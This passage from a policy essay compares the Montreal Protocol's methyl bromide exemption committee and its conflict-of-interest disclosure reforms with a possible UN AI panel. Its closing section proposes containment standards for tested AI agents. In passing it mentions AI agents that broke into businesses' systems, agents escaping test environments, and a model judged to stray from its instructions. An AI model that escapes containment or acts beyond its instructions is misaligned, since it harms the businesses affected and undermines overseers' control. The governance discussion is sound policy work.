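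But the treaty also allowed "critical use" exemptions, which let a government ask to keep using methyl bromide where farmers had no workable alternative. TEAP's methyl bromide committee assessed each request before governments voted. Company engineers had solved their employers' problem when they proved that water could clean circuit boards, but growers had a reason not to prove that alternatives worked, because they would then lose methyl bromide.

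By 2007 alternatives existed for more than 93% of uses, according to Common Dreams (2007), but the United States, Japan and Israel said that cost, regulation and local conditions left them little choice. David Doniger, an American environmental campaigner, blamed a "powerful lobby group of strawberry and vegetable growers". Local conditions did matter, since soil and climate vary much more than circuit boards do. This variation also made the growers' claims harder to check, and the people who knew a crop best often had a stake in the answer.

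Governments failed to settle the exemptions at a meeting in Nairobi in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004) reports that they compromised by setting separate caps on countries' use and production of methyl bromide. Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide in Montreal* claimed that the meeting had "rebuffed US demands" for larger exemptions, though the network had campaigned against them. The committee was also divided. One member, who opposed its advice to approve most of the requests, set up a table outside a meeting to display vegetables, melons and dates grown without methyl bromide.

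The Montreal meeting also ordered a review of the committee, including its members' conflicts of interest. Papers that the UNEP Ozone Secretariat prepared for the review show that members already had to fill in disclosure forms. Anyone who had helped prepare a request, or had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to leave the discussion. But the committee's chairs kept the forms, so a government that lost an exemption could not easily tell who had a stake in the decision.

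Later that year governments adopted the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, which set a fixed timetable for each year's requests. The 2012 rules tightened disclosure requirements for all TEAP committees. Members must declare their interests every year and report any change within 30 days. They may withhold commercially confidential information, but they must say they are doing so and stay out of all discussion of related topics. TEAP can exclude one of its members from a piece of work if three-quarters of the panel vote to do so.

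The secretariat now publishes the declarations online, so readers can judge for themselves how much a member's outside work matters. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, for example, one of the committee's chairs says she is a consultant who often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. The UN's AI panel has not published its own declarations.

These reforms made the committee easier to trust, but they didn't remove the reason to ask for exemptions. TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) shows that the committee was still assessing requests that year.

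### Engineers on an AI panel

An AI panel could copy TEAP's committees and disclosure rules fairly easily. Developers' staff already comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and a panel could make some of them full members. But TEAP's engineers were helping their employers meet a limit that governments had already agreed on, and AI developers face no comparable limit. The EU requires them to assess and reduce serious risks, but it sets no ceiling on a model's capabilities and no deadline for phasing anything out.

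An AI panel would also ask about the companies' main product. Asking OpenAI how it trains its models is more like asking DuPont for its next chemical than asking AT&T how it washes circuit boards. Engineers might be honest about it in private, but their employers would have good commercial reasons not to let them serve on the panel.

Containment would be a more promising subject. After the attack on Hugging Face, every developer that tests agents needs a reliable way to keep them inside the test environment, and few customers choose a chatbot based on how well its developer does this. If governments set a deadline for meeting a containment standard, engineers from rival companies might want to compare methods, as ICOLP's members did. Exemptions could discourage this, because a developer that could keep running risky tests by showing that containment was impractical would, like the strawberry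 growers, have an incentive to show that it was.

Finding members with opposing interests would be harder for an AI panel than it was for TEAP. Frontier developers compete with each other, but they would all benefit from a lenient standard. The panel would also need engineers from companies that a failure would harm, such as cloud providers, banks and businesses whose systems AI agents have already broken into.

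Governments would also have to agree on how to measure compliance with limits on AI models. With CFCs, they could count tonnes. But OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests gave opposite impressions of how well GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions, so whether a model met a limit could depend on who wrote the test.
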